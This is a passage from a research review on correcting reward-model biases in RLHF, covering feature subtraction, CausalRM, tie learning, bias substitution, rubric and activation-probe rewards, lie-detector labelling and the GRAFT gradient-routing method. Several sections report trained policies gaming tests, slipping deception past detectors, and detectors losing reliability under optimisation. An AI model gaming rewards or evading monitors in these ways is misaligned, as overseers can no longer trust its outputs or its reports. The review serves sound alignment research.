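Fein and colleagues remove a feature from a finished reward model without retraining it, a method they call mechanistic reward shaping. They collect pairs of answers that differ mainly in the unwanted feature, such as wordy and concise correct solutions to the same problem. They average φ over the wordy answers, subtract the average over the concise ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p. To score a new answer, they replace φ with

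φ − α(p·φ)p

and pass the result to the original score head. At α = 1, nothing along p remains.

With a linear head η, the edit lowers the score by α(p·φ)(η·p). Suppose η·p is 0.5, and p·φ is 4 for a wordy answer and 1 for a concise one. Wordiness then adds 2 points to the wordy answer's score and 0.5 to the concise one's. Full removal (α = 1) cancels this 1.5-point advantage, but it also deletes anything else that φ encodes along p.

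Correcting for length reduced the rank correlation between length and score from 0.611 to 0.067 in the DeBERTa model. The side effects were small, with average accuracy on RewardBench 2 falling from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues also tried best-of-N selection, which samples N answers from a fixed policy and keeps the highest-scoring one. With 64 answers to each mathematics problem, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. They did not train a policy on the corrected scores.

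Other features were harder to remove cleanly. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions they ranked correctly without the suggestion. Removing a direction for agreement with the user also reduced agreement with users who were right, or had other drawbacks.

Removing stated confidence from the reward gave mixed results. The researchers attached a low, medium or high confidence label to each answer, then measured the correlation between the reward model's preference for higher confidence and whether it ranked the correct answer first. Fully removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, where those directions apparently carried useful information about correctness.

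### Splitting the representation

Subtraction requires the developer to name the unwanted feature. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid this with a reward model called CausalRM. An encoder turns φ into two vectors: a causal part, meant to contain whatever makes answers better, and a non-causal part for everything else. The score head receives only the causal part. Training then combines four pressures:

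- The causal part has to predict people's choices.
- A penalty limits how much information the causal part carries.
- A decoder has to reconstruct φ from both parts together, so information dropped from one tends to end up in the other.
- A second head tries to predict people's choices from the non-causal part, and the encoder learns to make this difficult.

Yang and colleagues trained policies with PPO on CausalRM and three other reward models. InfoRM limits the information in the representation but does not split it. GoalRM learns representations that contrast good and bad answers. The table gives averages over two mathematics benchmarks.

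| Reward model | Its accuracy on comparisons | Trained policy's accuracy on problems |
|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | – | 66.9% |
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

CausalRM produced the best policy. InfoRM's accuracy on comparisons was only 1.8 points below the standard model's, but the policy trained with it solved far fewer problems, so comparison accuracy was a poor predictor of the training outcome in this case.

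In another test, the researchers planted a spurious feature by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. If they added the phrase to each answer independently, then in pairs where only one answer had it, that answer was the chosen one 94% of the time. On test comparisons where the phrase no longer indicated the better answer, the standard reward model was 11.4 points less accurate than a version trained on clean data, while CausalRM lost only 1.7 points.

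It is unclear why CausalRM resists the phrase, since nothing in its training objective identifies the phrase as non-causal. Because the phrase predicts people's choices, the preference loss is lower when the causal part encodes it, and the adversarial head pushes it out of the non-causal part. The information penalty may have helped, but no architecture can separate two features that always occur together in the comparisons. "Causal" describes the design's goal, which the method does not guarantee.

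### Training on ties

New data can separate such features. In the earlier example, every chosen answer was correct and long, so the weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) on correctness and length fitted the data equally well. If we add a pair of correct answers, one long and one short, and label them equally good, only (2, 0) matches the new label. It gives both answers the same score, while (0, 2) scores the long one 2 points higher.

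Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, study how to choose such pairs, which they call ties. A tie contains two answers of equal quality that differ only in spurious features. Training treats each answer as the winner half the time, so if m is the difference between their scores, the loss is

−½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)].

The loss on a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the difference between the two responses' scores, m, is 0, and it rises to 1.13 when m = 2. The correction is proportional to tanh(m/2), which is 0 at m = 0, 0.10 at m = 0.2 and 0.76 at m = 2, so a tie that the model already scores equally produces no correction. To select useful ties with less computation, the researchers train a model on the original comparisons, score a pool of candidate ties, and keep those with the largest gaps. They then train a new model on the comparisons and the selected ties together.

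They tested the rule on Llama-3.2-1B with direct preference optimisation, which scores a response by its log-probability under the policy relative to the starting policy. In a hotel recommendation task, details such as the building's age accompanied better hotels in training but worse ones in the test. Accuracy was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ties. In a task where the number of emojis was the spurious feature, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

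These tasks suit the method because a program can swap a hotel's details or delete emojis without affecting quality. Length is harder to handle because cutting a paragraph from an explanation may make it worse, and labelling the two versions as a tie would then teach the reward model to ignore a real difference in quality. Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties from natural data.

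### Substituting one bias for another

Even if a developer removes length from the reward, the reward may still depend on confident wording, flattery and other spurious features. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study cases where removing one such feature shifts the training pressure to another.

Their analysis starts with a list of measured traits, t = (t₁, …, t_K), such as length and stated confidence. The linear reliance of a reward r on these traits is

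g = (average of t tᵀ)⁻¹ × (average of t · r),

where both averages run over a fixed set of test answers. These are the coefficients from regressing the score on the traits. To remove trait i, the developer subtracts its estimated contribution:

r′ = r − gᵢ tᵢ.

On the same test answers, the new coefficient for trait i is exactly zero and the others are unchanged, so the removal will always pass a test that uses those answers to measure reliance on trait i. But training depends on the policy's own answers, in which the traits may be correlated differently.

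Lamparth and colleagues classify the result by comparing the best policy under r with the best policy under r′, at the same β.

| True reward | Other spurious traits stay the same | Another spurious trait changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful removal | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Whether the method succeeds can also depend on which test answers the developer used to estimate gᵢ.

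### Why a fixed set of answers is not enough

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish successful removal from contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection. Their proof is an example with three traits (length, confidence and correctness), each with mean 0 and variance 1. The true reward is correctness, and the proxy reward is the sum of all three. The traits are independent among the test answers, so the reliance is (1, 1, 1), and removing length leaves confidence plus correctness.

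When the traits are normally distributed, the covariance rule gives the exact effect of the edit. The edit changes average confidence by −1/β times the correlation between length and confidence, and average correctness by −1/β times the correlation between length and correctness. The table shows a version of the example with β = 1 and four starting policies whose answers have different correlations between the traits.

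| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful removal |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test answers, the rewards and the edit are the same in all four rows, so any test on those answers gives the same result in every row, even if the tester knows every answer's true reward.

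In the original proof, length and confidence are positively correlated in the two cases of redirection, so confidence falls. The classification still calls this redirection because it counts a change in either direction. It would therefore label a removal that made answers both shorter and less overconfident a "contaminated" success, which seems too harsh. Reversing the sign of the correlation, as in the table, shows that the proof also covers the more worrying case, where confidence rises.

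The theorem shows that all four outcomes are possible, but not how often each occurs. It also requires test answers from a source other than the starting policy. If the answers come from that policy and β is known, a developer can estimate what the trained policy would do by weighting each answer by exp(r/β). The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely gives.

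Accuracy tests also don't detect changes in the scale of the scores, even though halving every score has the same effect on the best policy as doubling β, the weight on the KL penalty. Subtracting a feature usually changes the spread of the scores, so a policy may change less in training after the removal only because the reward is weaker relative to the KL penalty.

### A length penalty in practice

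To look for substitution in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps of GRPO, using Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting with four random seeds.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
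| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended factual questions) | 56% | 41% |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the changes in both. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty had worked.

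Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution, in which the policy lost one way of earning reward and used confident wording instead. The measurements are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it. Hedging takes tokens, so a length penalty discourages it even if confidence does not affect the reward model's score. Shorter answers may also leave the policy fewer tokens to work out a fact, which would lower accuracy without any shift towards confidence. The rise in confidence was small compared with the 15-point loss of accuracy.

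The choice of reward model also matters, because Fein and colleagues list this Skywork model among those that already overcorrect for length. The penalty was a fixed amount rather than an estimate of the model's bias. The experiment may therefore show the effect of penalising length too heavily more than the effect of removing an existing bias. Either way, the policy's answers became shorter, as intended, but less accurate.

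Sycophancy did not change significantly in these runs, although it can be linked to length. The researchers collected 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore make a policy with this pattern more sycophantic.

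### What published methods measured

Lamparth and colleagues also retested an existing correction that estimates the relationship between length and score across a whole dataset and subtracts it. On one set of prompts, it reduced the average strength of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But training and best-of-N selection compare answers to the same prompt, and within prompts, all four of the newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, three of them with a stronger length bias than before. One model's best-of-N accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points.

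They then surveyed 30 published methods for removing biases from preference learning. For five of the methods, they found evidence that true reward fell in at least one setting. The evidence for two of these five came from their own retests. One of the two was the direction-subtraction method of Fein and colleagues, which still improved results for four of five reward models. Another 12 methods improved the trained policy's true reward, but their developers did not report the effect on a stated list of other spurious traits. The remaining 13 had no measurement of how the policy's true reward changed.

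None of the 30 therefore had enough evidence to establish successful removal, but that does not mean they all failed. The twelve with better policies may well have been worth using, even if some other bias grew. CausalRM's gains in mathematics are likewise evidence of a better policy, but they do not rule out a contaminated success.

### The same gap without any removal

Fluri and colleagues showed that a reward model with low average error can still train a bad policy, and this applies even if nobody has edited the reward. Lukas Fluri's summary of the work gives the example of a chatbot whose developers train a reward model to penalise harmful answers. People can write a harmful answer in many styles, including one that replaces every space with a cat emoji. If the reward model overrates answers in such a rare style, its average error barely rises, but the policy may learn to use that style.

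More varied data cannot always guarantee that a reward model with low average error won't favor a bad policy. Suppose there are 100 bad policies, each using a different style, with no overlap between their answers. In any dataset, at least one of those styles must make up no more than 1% of the answers. If the developer accepts an average error of 1%, some reward model will meet that standard and still make the bad policy that uses that style optimal. This worst-case result shows that such a reward model exists, but ordinary training may be unlikely to produce it.

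The problem Fluri and colleagues describe comes from errors on rare answers, so better coverage of those answers would reduce it. In Lamparth and colleagues' proof, the tester already knows the true reward of every test answer, so more accurate labels would not help. The tester doesn't know how the traits are correlated in the policy's answers.

### Testing the trained policy

The remedy is to compare policies instead of reward models. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising once against the original reward and once against the edited one, by best-of-N selection or a short training run, and measuring the resulting answers. The developer should record the true reward and several traits that the edit did not target, which should include length, confidence and sycophancy. They prove that these measurements are enough to classify the outcome, a result that follows almost directly from the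 definitions in their table.

They also recommend repeating the test with at least two starting policies from different model families, since the same edit can help one and harm another. If true reward falls, the developer can try removing only part of the feature. An improvement suggests that full removal took out too much. If no amount of removal helps, the feature probably carried useful information.

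This takes much more work than scoring a fixed set of answers. Two rewards, two starting policies and four random seeds require 16 training runs, and adding three partial strengths brings the total to 40. Best-of-N selection avoids the training, but it can only choose among answers the starting policy already gives.

Measuring the true reward may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. TriviaQA has an answer key, but developers use learned reward models mainly for tasks without one. A language model judging by the same criteria as the reward model would probably make the same mistakes. Developers also have to choose the list of traits in advance, so the policy may have moved towards a spurious feature that nobody thought to include, even if none of the measured traits changes.

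## Giving the reward more features to read

When the reward does not measure something that matters, such as whether a claim is true, the developer has to add a feature rather than remove one. The new feature can come from a more detailed grader or from a language model's internal activations. A detector can also shape training without contributing to the reward.

### Rubrics and judges that reason

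With a rubric, φ becomes a list of scores that people can read, one for each criterion. But the policy still receives a single weighted total, as *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) points out. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 3 points for the right dose, 2 for naming the side effects and 1 for plain language. An answer that gets only the dose right scores 3, and so does an answer that gets everything right except the dose. GRPO therefore gets the same reward for both answers, even though their scores differ on every criterion. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 would give each combination of criteria a different total.

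Separate criteria also reduce random error in the total, provided the judge's mistakes on them are independent. They may not be, because a judge that misreads the answer can get several criteria wrong at once.

*AMARIS* (2026) compares policies trained on rubric scores with policies trained on one overall score from the same judge model. The judge giving the overall score also received a reference answer where one existed. Even so, the policies trained on the overall score did worse on all seven benchmarks, by 1.2 to 3.9 points.

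Comparisons with conventional reward models give less consistent results. In *Open Rubric System* (2026), some reward models that ranked over 90% of easy pairs correctly fell below 50% on pairs with subtler differences, while rubric scoring was steadier. *RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 reward models on pairs of responses that were equally correct but differed in style. Conventional models best balanced accuracy and consistency, and judges that generate text before deciding did much worse on writing tasks.

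The quality of the rubric matters too. In *C2* (2026), a judge based on Qwen3-8B that reasoned before choosing an answer scored 81.3% on RM-Bench, a test for reward models. Training it with both helpful and misleading rubrics raised its score to 87.8%. But when a judge based on a weaker model simply wrote its own rubrics, its average accuracy fell from 55.0% to 52.8%.

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a proof that any fixed, finite list of criteria, however long, entirely misses some possible true reward, though it may be one that nobody cares about. Adding criteria can also raise the agreement cost by exposing preferences that no single score can reproduce.

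The reward may also fail to target a fault that the grader detects. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 1,000 mathematics solutions by Qwen3-8B. In solutions with the right final answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong. A single score per answer rewards those steps as much as the correct ones, and scoring each step separately avoids this.

### Rewards from a model's activations

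Checking the facts in a long answer takes a lot of work, because the answer may contain dozens of claims that each need a web search. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this checking once and trained probes to predict the results. The researchers, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire, applied their method to Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. They call it reinforcement learning from feature rewards.

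The researchers took about 20,000 questions on subjects such as biography, medicine and law, and sampled four long answers to each from Gemma. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted about 5 million checkable claims from the answers and searched the web for evidence on each. It checked every claim twice, and they treated a claim as unresolved if the two verdicts differed. About 65% of the claims had support, 23% did not, and the rest were unresolved.

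They used these labels to train two probes on Gemma's activations. One reads layer 20 and marks which tokens belong to the same claim. The other reads layers 20 and 30 across the whole claim and estimates the probability that it is false. If this probability reaches 0.7, the policy has to respond to the claim in a separate context by maintaining, retracting or correcting it.

The researchers also had Gemini grade the original Gemma's responses to false claims. Gemini judged about 69% of the retractions sound, but only 15% of the corrections. The researchers trained two more probes to predict these grades, one for corrections and one for retractions.

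The reward combines these probes' estimates with checks by the original Gemma, which acts as a judge of readability and relevance:

- An unreadable or badly formatted response gets −0.2.
- A vague response gets 0, as does one that maintains the claim or does not match the chosen action.
- Any other correction gets the probe's estimate that it is right, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. If it fails a stricter test of how specific it is, it gets at most 0.65.
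- Any other retraction gets the probe's estimate minus an adjustment λ, limited to the same range and then multiplied by 0.65.

With λ at 0.1, a correction with an estimate of 0.8 earns a reward of 0.8, and a retraction with an estimate of 0.9 earns 0.52. Retracting is much easier than correcting, so without this discount the policy could earn high rewards by retracting nearly everything. Training adjusts λ to keep the ratio of corrections to retractions at about 60 to 40. Each update compares 32 responses to the same flagged claim, and the main run lasted 360 updates.

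The reward probes read the middle layers of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the policy's response. The reward is therefore still a function of the text, g(φ), where φ is now the activations in those layers and g is a probe. The method uses features that a model already encodes.

A test without any fine-tuning supports this interpretation. The researchers sampled 256 responses to each flagged claim from the original Gemma, then chose the best one either with the probes or by asking Gemma to rate each response from 1 to 10. The probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma's. Some of that gap may exist because the probes were trained on hundreds of thousands of Gemini grades, while Gemma rated the responses without that training.

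The probes can only detect errors that leave a trace in Gemma's activations. With corrections inserted into the answers, 85% of the claims the probes flagged were false, but the probes caught only 56% of the false claims.

### Where the 58% came from

The system reduced hallucinations by 58% compared with the original Gemma when the probes ran alongside the trained model and chose the best of 32 responses to each flagged claim. Prasad and colleagues divide this reduction into three parts.

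| Source of the improvement | Share of original hallucinations removed |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims in the first place | 10% |
| Corrections inserted into an answer prevent later false claims | 35% |
| Corrections and retractions resolve the flagged claims themselves | 13% |

The trained model without the probes would therefore give a reduction of only 10%. The original Gemma achieved about 31% with the probes and inserted corrections, before any reinforcement learning.

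The 10% is still informative because the reward scored only the responses to flagged claims, not the answers that contained them. The lower rate of false claims in ordinary answers therefore looks like a side effect of the policy's practice at correcting errors.

The trained model made about as many checkable claims per answer as the original (63.4 versus 63.6), so it did not reduce its false claims by saying less. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks stayed close to the original's, and the largest drop was 2 points on MMLU. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. However, when the system inserted many corrections, or severe ones, into the same answer, the text sometimes became incoherent.

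Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation, using the same prompts. If the policy had learned to exploit Gemini's mistakes, the evaluation would have counted this as an improvement. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce that risk.

The method's clearest advantage is its low cost. Computing rewards for the first 300 updates cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

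### A robot that gained nothing

An internal feature can be easy to optimise without being useful as a reward. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, presented at ICML in 2026, reports a negative result for Octo-Base, a model that controls a simulated robot. The experiment used a sparse autoencoder to find features in Octo's activations, some of which accompanied success in a small pilot. It then sampled several action sequences and chose the one that scored highest on those features.

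The chosen sequences scored far higher than random ones, but the robot completed its task in only one of four trials. It had the same success rate when the experimenters chose sequences at random or used random features. With Octo's normal procedure, it succeeded in all four. Four trials are too few to show that the features did harm, but there is no sign that they helped.

Goodfire's probes learned from graded examples of the responses that the policy would later produce, so their training target was close to the desired outcome. The robot features, by contrast, were only correlated with success among the actions that Octo usually took. Such a correlation may disappear once a system selects for the feature, as with the fast-spinning robot arm in the reaching task.

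### Lie detectors that help to label comparisons

A developer can also use an internal signal earlier in the process, to decide who labels a comparison. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested this on models with up to 405 billion parameters in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. Their lie detector is a linear probe that reads the original model's middle-layer activation at the end of each answer.

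The comparisons came from DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 prompts that each have a truthful answer and a deceptive one. Answers that the detector did not flag went to a simulated cheap labeller, who believed lies, and flagged answers went to an expensive one, who did not. A lie that the detector missed received 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a flagged lie −1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores gave a missed lie a 73% chance of being preferred to the truthful answer, and a flagged lie a 12% chance. A reward model was trained on the resulting labels, and a policy was then trained on the reward model's scores.

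With a detector that caught 99% of lies in the labelling data, undetected deception occurred in 34% of the trained 1-billion-parameter model's answers and 14% of the 405-billion-parameter model's. Larger models also told fewer lies before reinforcement learning began, which accounts for part of the trend. In most experiments, the starting model's honesty mattered about as much as the reward model's preference between undetected lies and truthful answers.

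The detector performed much worse on unfamiliar data. When trained on similar data, it caught 90% of lies from models above 1 billion parameters while flagging fewer than 3% of truthful answers. Training it on a different dataset raised this false-alarm rate above 30% for the Qwen models.

A cheaper version of the method gave every flagged answer −1 without consulting the expensive labeller, and false alarms did surprisingly little damage to it. Part of the reason is that false alarms make the labels noisier, but the labels still favour the truthful answer in most pairs. If the detector catches 99% of lies and raises no false alarms, the labels favour the truthful answer in 87% of pairs. If it also flags half of the truthful answers, independently of whether it flags the lie, the figure is still 69%.

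These conditions were favourable. Every comparison paired a truthful answer with a deceptive one, whereas most pairs in real preference data contain no such contrast. The lies also contradicted information in the prompt, so a careful reader could have caught them. Lies about hidden information would be a harder test, and access to activations might be more valuable there.

### The dispute over training on internal signals

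Critics of these methods argue that a detector tends to become less reliable once a model is trained against it, so developers would lose a way to check the finished model. They would rather use internal signals only for audits.

Defenders reply that all reinforcement fine-tuning optimises an imperfect signal. A conventional reward model with a linear head is much like a probe on a network's last layer. They also argue that if a probe is accurate, nearly all the variation in reward comes from the behaviour it is supposed to detect, so training has little to reinforce besides the intended change.

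The correlation rule supports this argument in a simple case. Suppose half of a policy's answers are bad, and a probe flags 99% of the bad ones and none of the good ones. Flagged answers earn 0 and all others earn 1. Good answers then gain probability 100 times as fast as missed bad ones, because there are 100 times as many. Both earn the same reward, so the best policy keeps their odds at 100 to 1. As β falls, the share of bad answers drops from 50% to about 1%.

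The argument is weaker if bad answers that the probe misses earn more reward than good answers. This can happen when a shortcut always passes a test that honest work sometimes fails. If good answers earn 0.8 on average and missed bad answers earn 1, the share of bad answers falls from 50% to 18% at β = 0.5 and to 4% at β = 0.2, but rises again to 35% at β = 0.05. The probe's accuracy on the starting policy's answers is 99% at every β.

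Even where bad answers earn no extra reward, the defence depends on good answers being common. Only 15% of the original Gemma's corrections were sound. If a probe accepted all of these and one in ten of the others, over a third of the corrections it accepted would be wrong.

The limited evidence so far favours the defenders. After training, Prasad and colleagues' reward probes selected equally good responses whether they read the original model's activations or the trained model's. Goodfire's own account of the work, *Features as Rewards*, presents this as an encouraging first data point. The test used a single training run, and the researchers accept that more optimisation might change the result. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoided the issue by using their detector only to label data.

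Both sides could be right about different uses. An error in a factual correction may gain the policy little, whereas undetected cheating on a coding task can earn full reward. Before training, it is therefore worth measuring how much extra reward the policy could get from behaviour the detector misses. A developer who trains on a detector would also need an independent way to check the result.

### Using a detector to decide where learning is stored

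*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAFT, a method that keeps the detector out of the reward. GRAFT adds two adapters to every layer of a frozen model. The "retain" adapter is meant to hold desired behaviour and the "forget" adapter undesired behaviour.

During training, the model answers with both adapters active. If a monitor flags an answer, only the forget adapter learns from it, at double strength. Both adapters learn from unflagged answers. In some steps, the model also trains with the retain adapter alone, usually on separate tasks where cheating is impossible. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

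Suppose a group contains four attempts at a task. An honest success and a flagged cheat each earn 1, and two failures earn 0. GRAFT subtracts the average reward of the three unflagged attempts, 1/3, from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation of all four rewards, 0.5. The honest success gets an advantage of 1.33 and each failure gets −0.67, and these three attempts update both adapters. The cheat also gets an advantage of 1.33, but it updates only the forget adapter.

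The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on an arithmetic puzzle in which the model had to return a solution and the test that checked it. The grader gave full reward whenever the solution passed that test, so the model could cheat in several ways. The monitor caught every case of one kind of cheating and no cases of the other kinds.

| Training method | Attempts that cheated afterwards |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | Most |
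| Penalty on flagged answers | About 26%, none of them detectable |
| Two adapters, but no use of the monitor | About 22% |
| GRAFT | Almost none |

Before the deletion, the GRAFT model used the detectable form of cheating on up to 38% of attempts. After the deletion, its solve rate on a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's, matching the best of the other methods.

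Ward and colleagues also tried six toy tasks with SmolLM2-135M, a very small model. On average, GRAFT left less cheating than any other method they tested while still improving on the intended task. But in these tasks, the steps that used only the retain adapter included a penalty on flagged answers, so the monitor had some influence on the reward.

A third experiment used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3-32B on records of other models doing coding tasks. Half the records contained cheating, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. When a prompt told the trained model to cheat on 99 new tasks, it never did. Qwen3-32B without this training cheated on about 30%, as did a model trained only on honest records. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring an instruction is not always desirable. Without the instruction, nearly all the methods produced little cheating, so the comparison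 was inconclusive.

GRAFT shows that an answer's quality can affect training other than through the reward. An honest success and a flagged cheat can earn the same score, but only the honest success changes the part of the model that the developer keeps. The reward doesn't have to distinguish bad answers from good ones, but the monitor still has to detect some of the bad ones.

GRAFT also removes cheating that the monitor misses, though the reason is less clear. One possible reason is that a policy already earning full reward from detectable cheating has little to gain by finding another kind. This cannot explain the supervised experiment, because its training records were fixed. The forget adapter may already make the missed cheating likely, which leaves less for the retain adapter to learn. It may also absorb most of each update, because it already contains related features. Ward and colleagues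 call their evidence for absorption weak.

The monitor's labels seem hard to do without. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* states that routing can work with 40–50% of the labels missing. The paper then tries using almost no labels, relying instead on directions in the model's activations, but finds that this does not work in realistic settings.

With GRAFT, useful skills can end up in the forget adapter and be deleted with it. The method often did worse on the intended task than a reward penalty. If the policy starts cheating on every attempt, training has no honest successes to reinforce. Deleting the adapter also doesn't remove undetected cheating that has too little in common with the cheating the monitor catches.

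The reinforcement learning experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters, tasks with a single response, and monitors that followed simple rules. A language model acting as the monitor might make mistakes that are harder to predict. Ward and colleagues also chose tasks on which reward penalties lead to undetected cheating, and did not measure how often that happens in practice.
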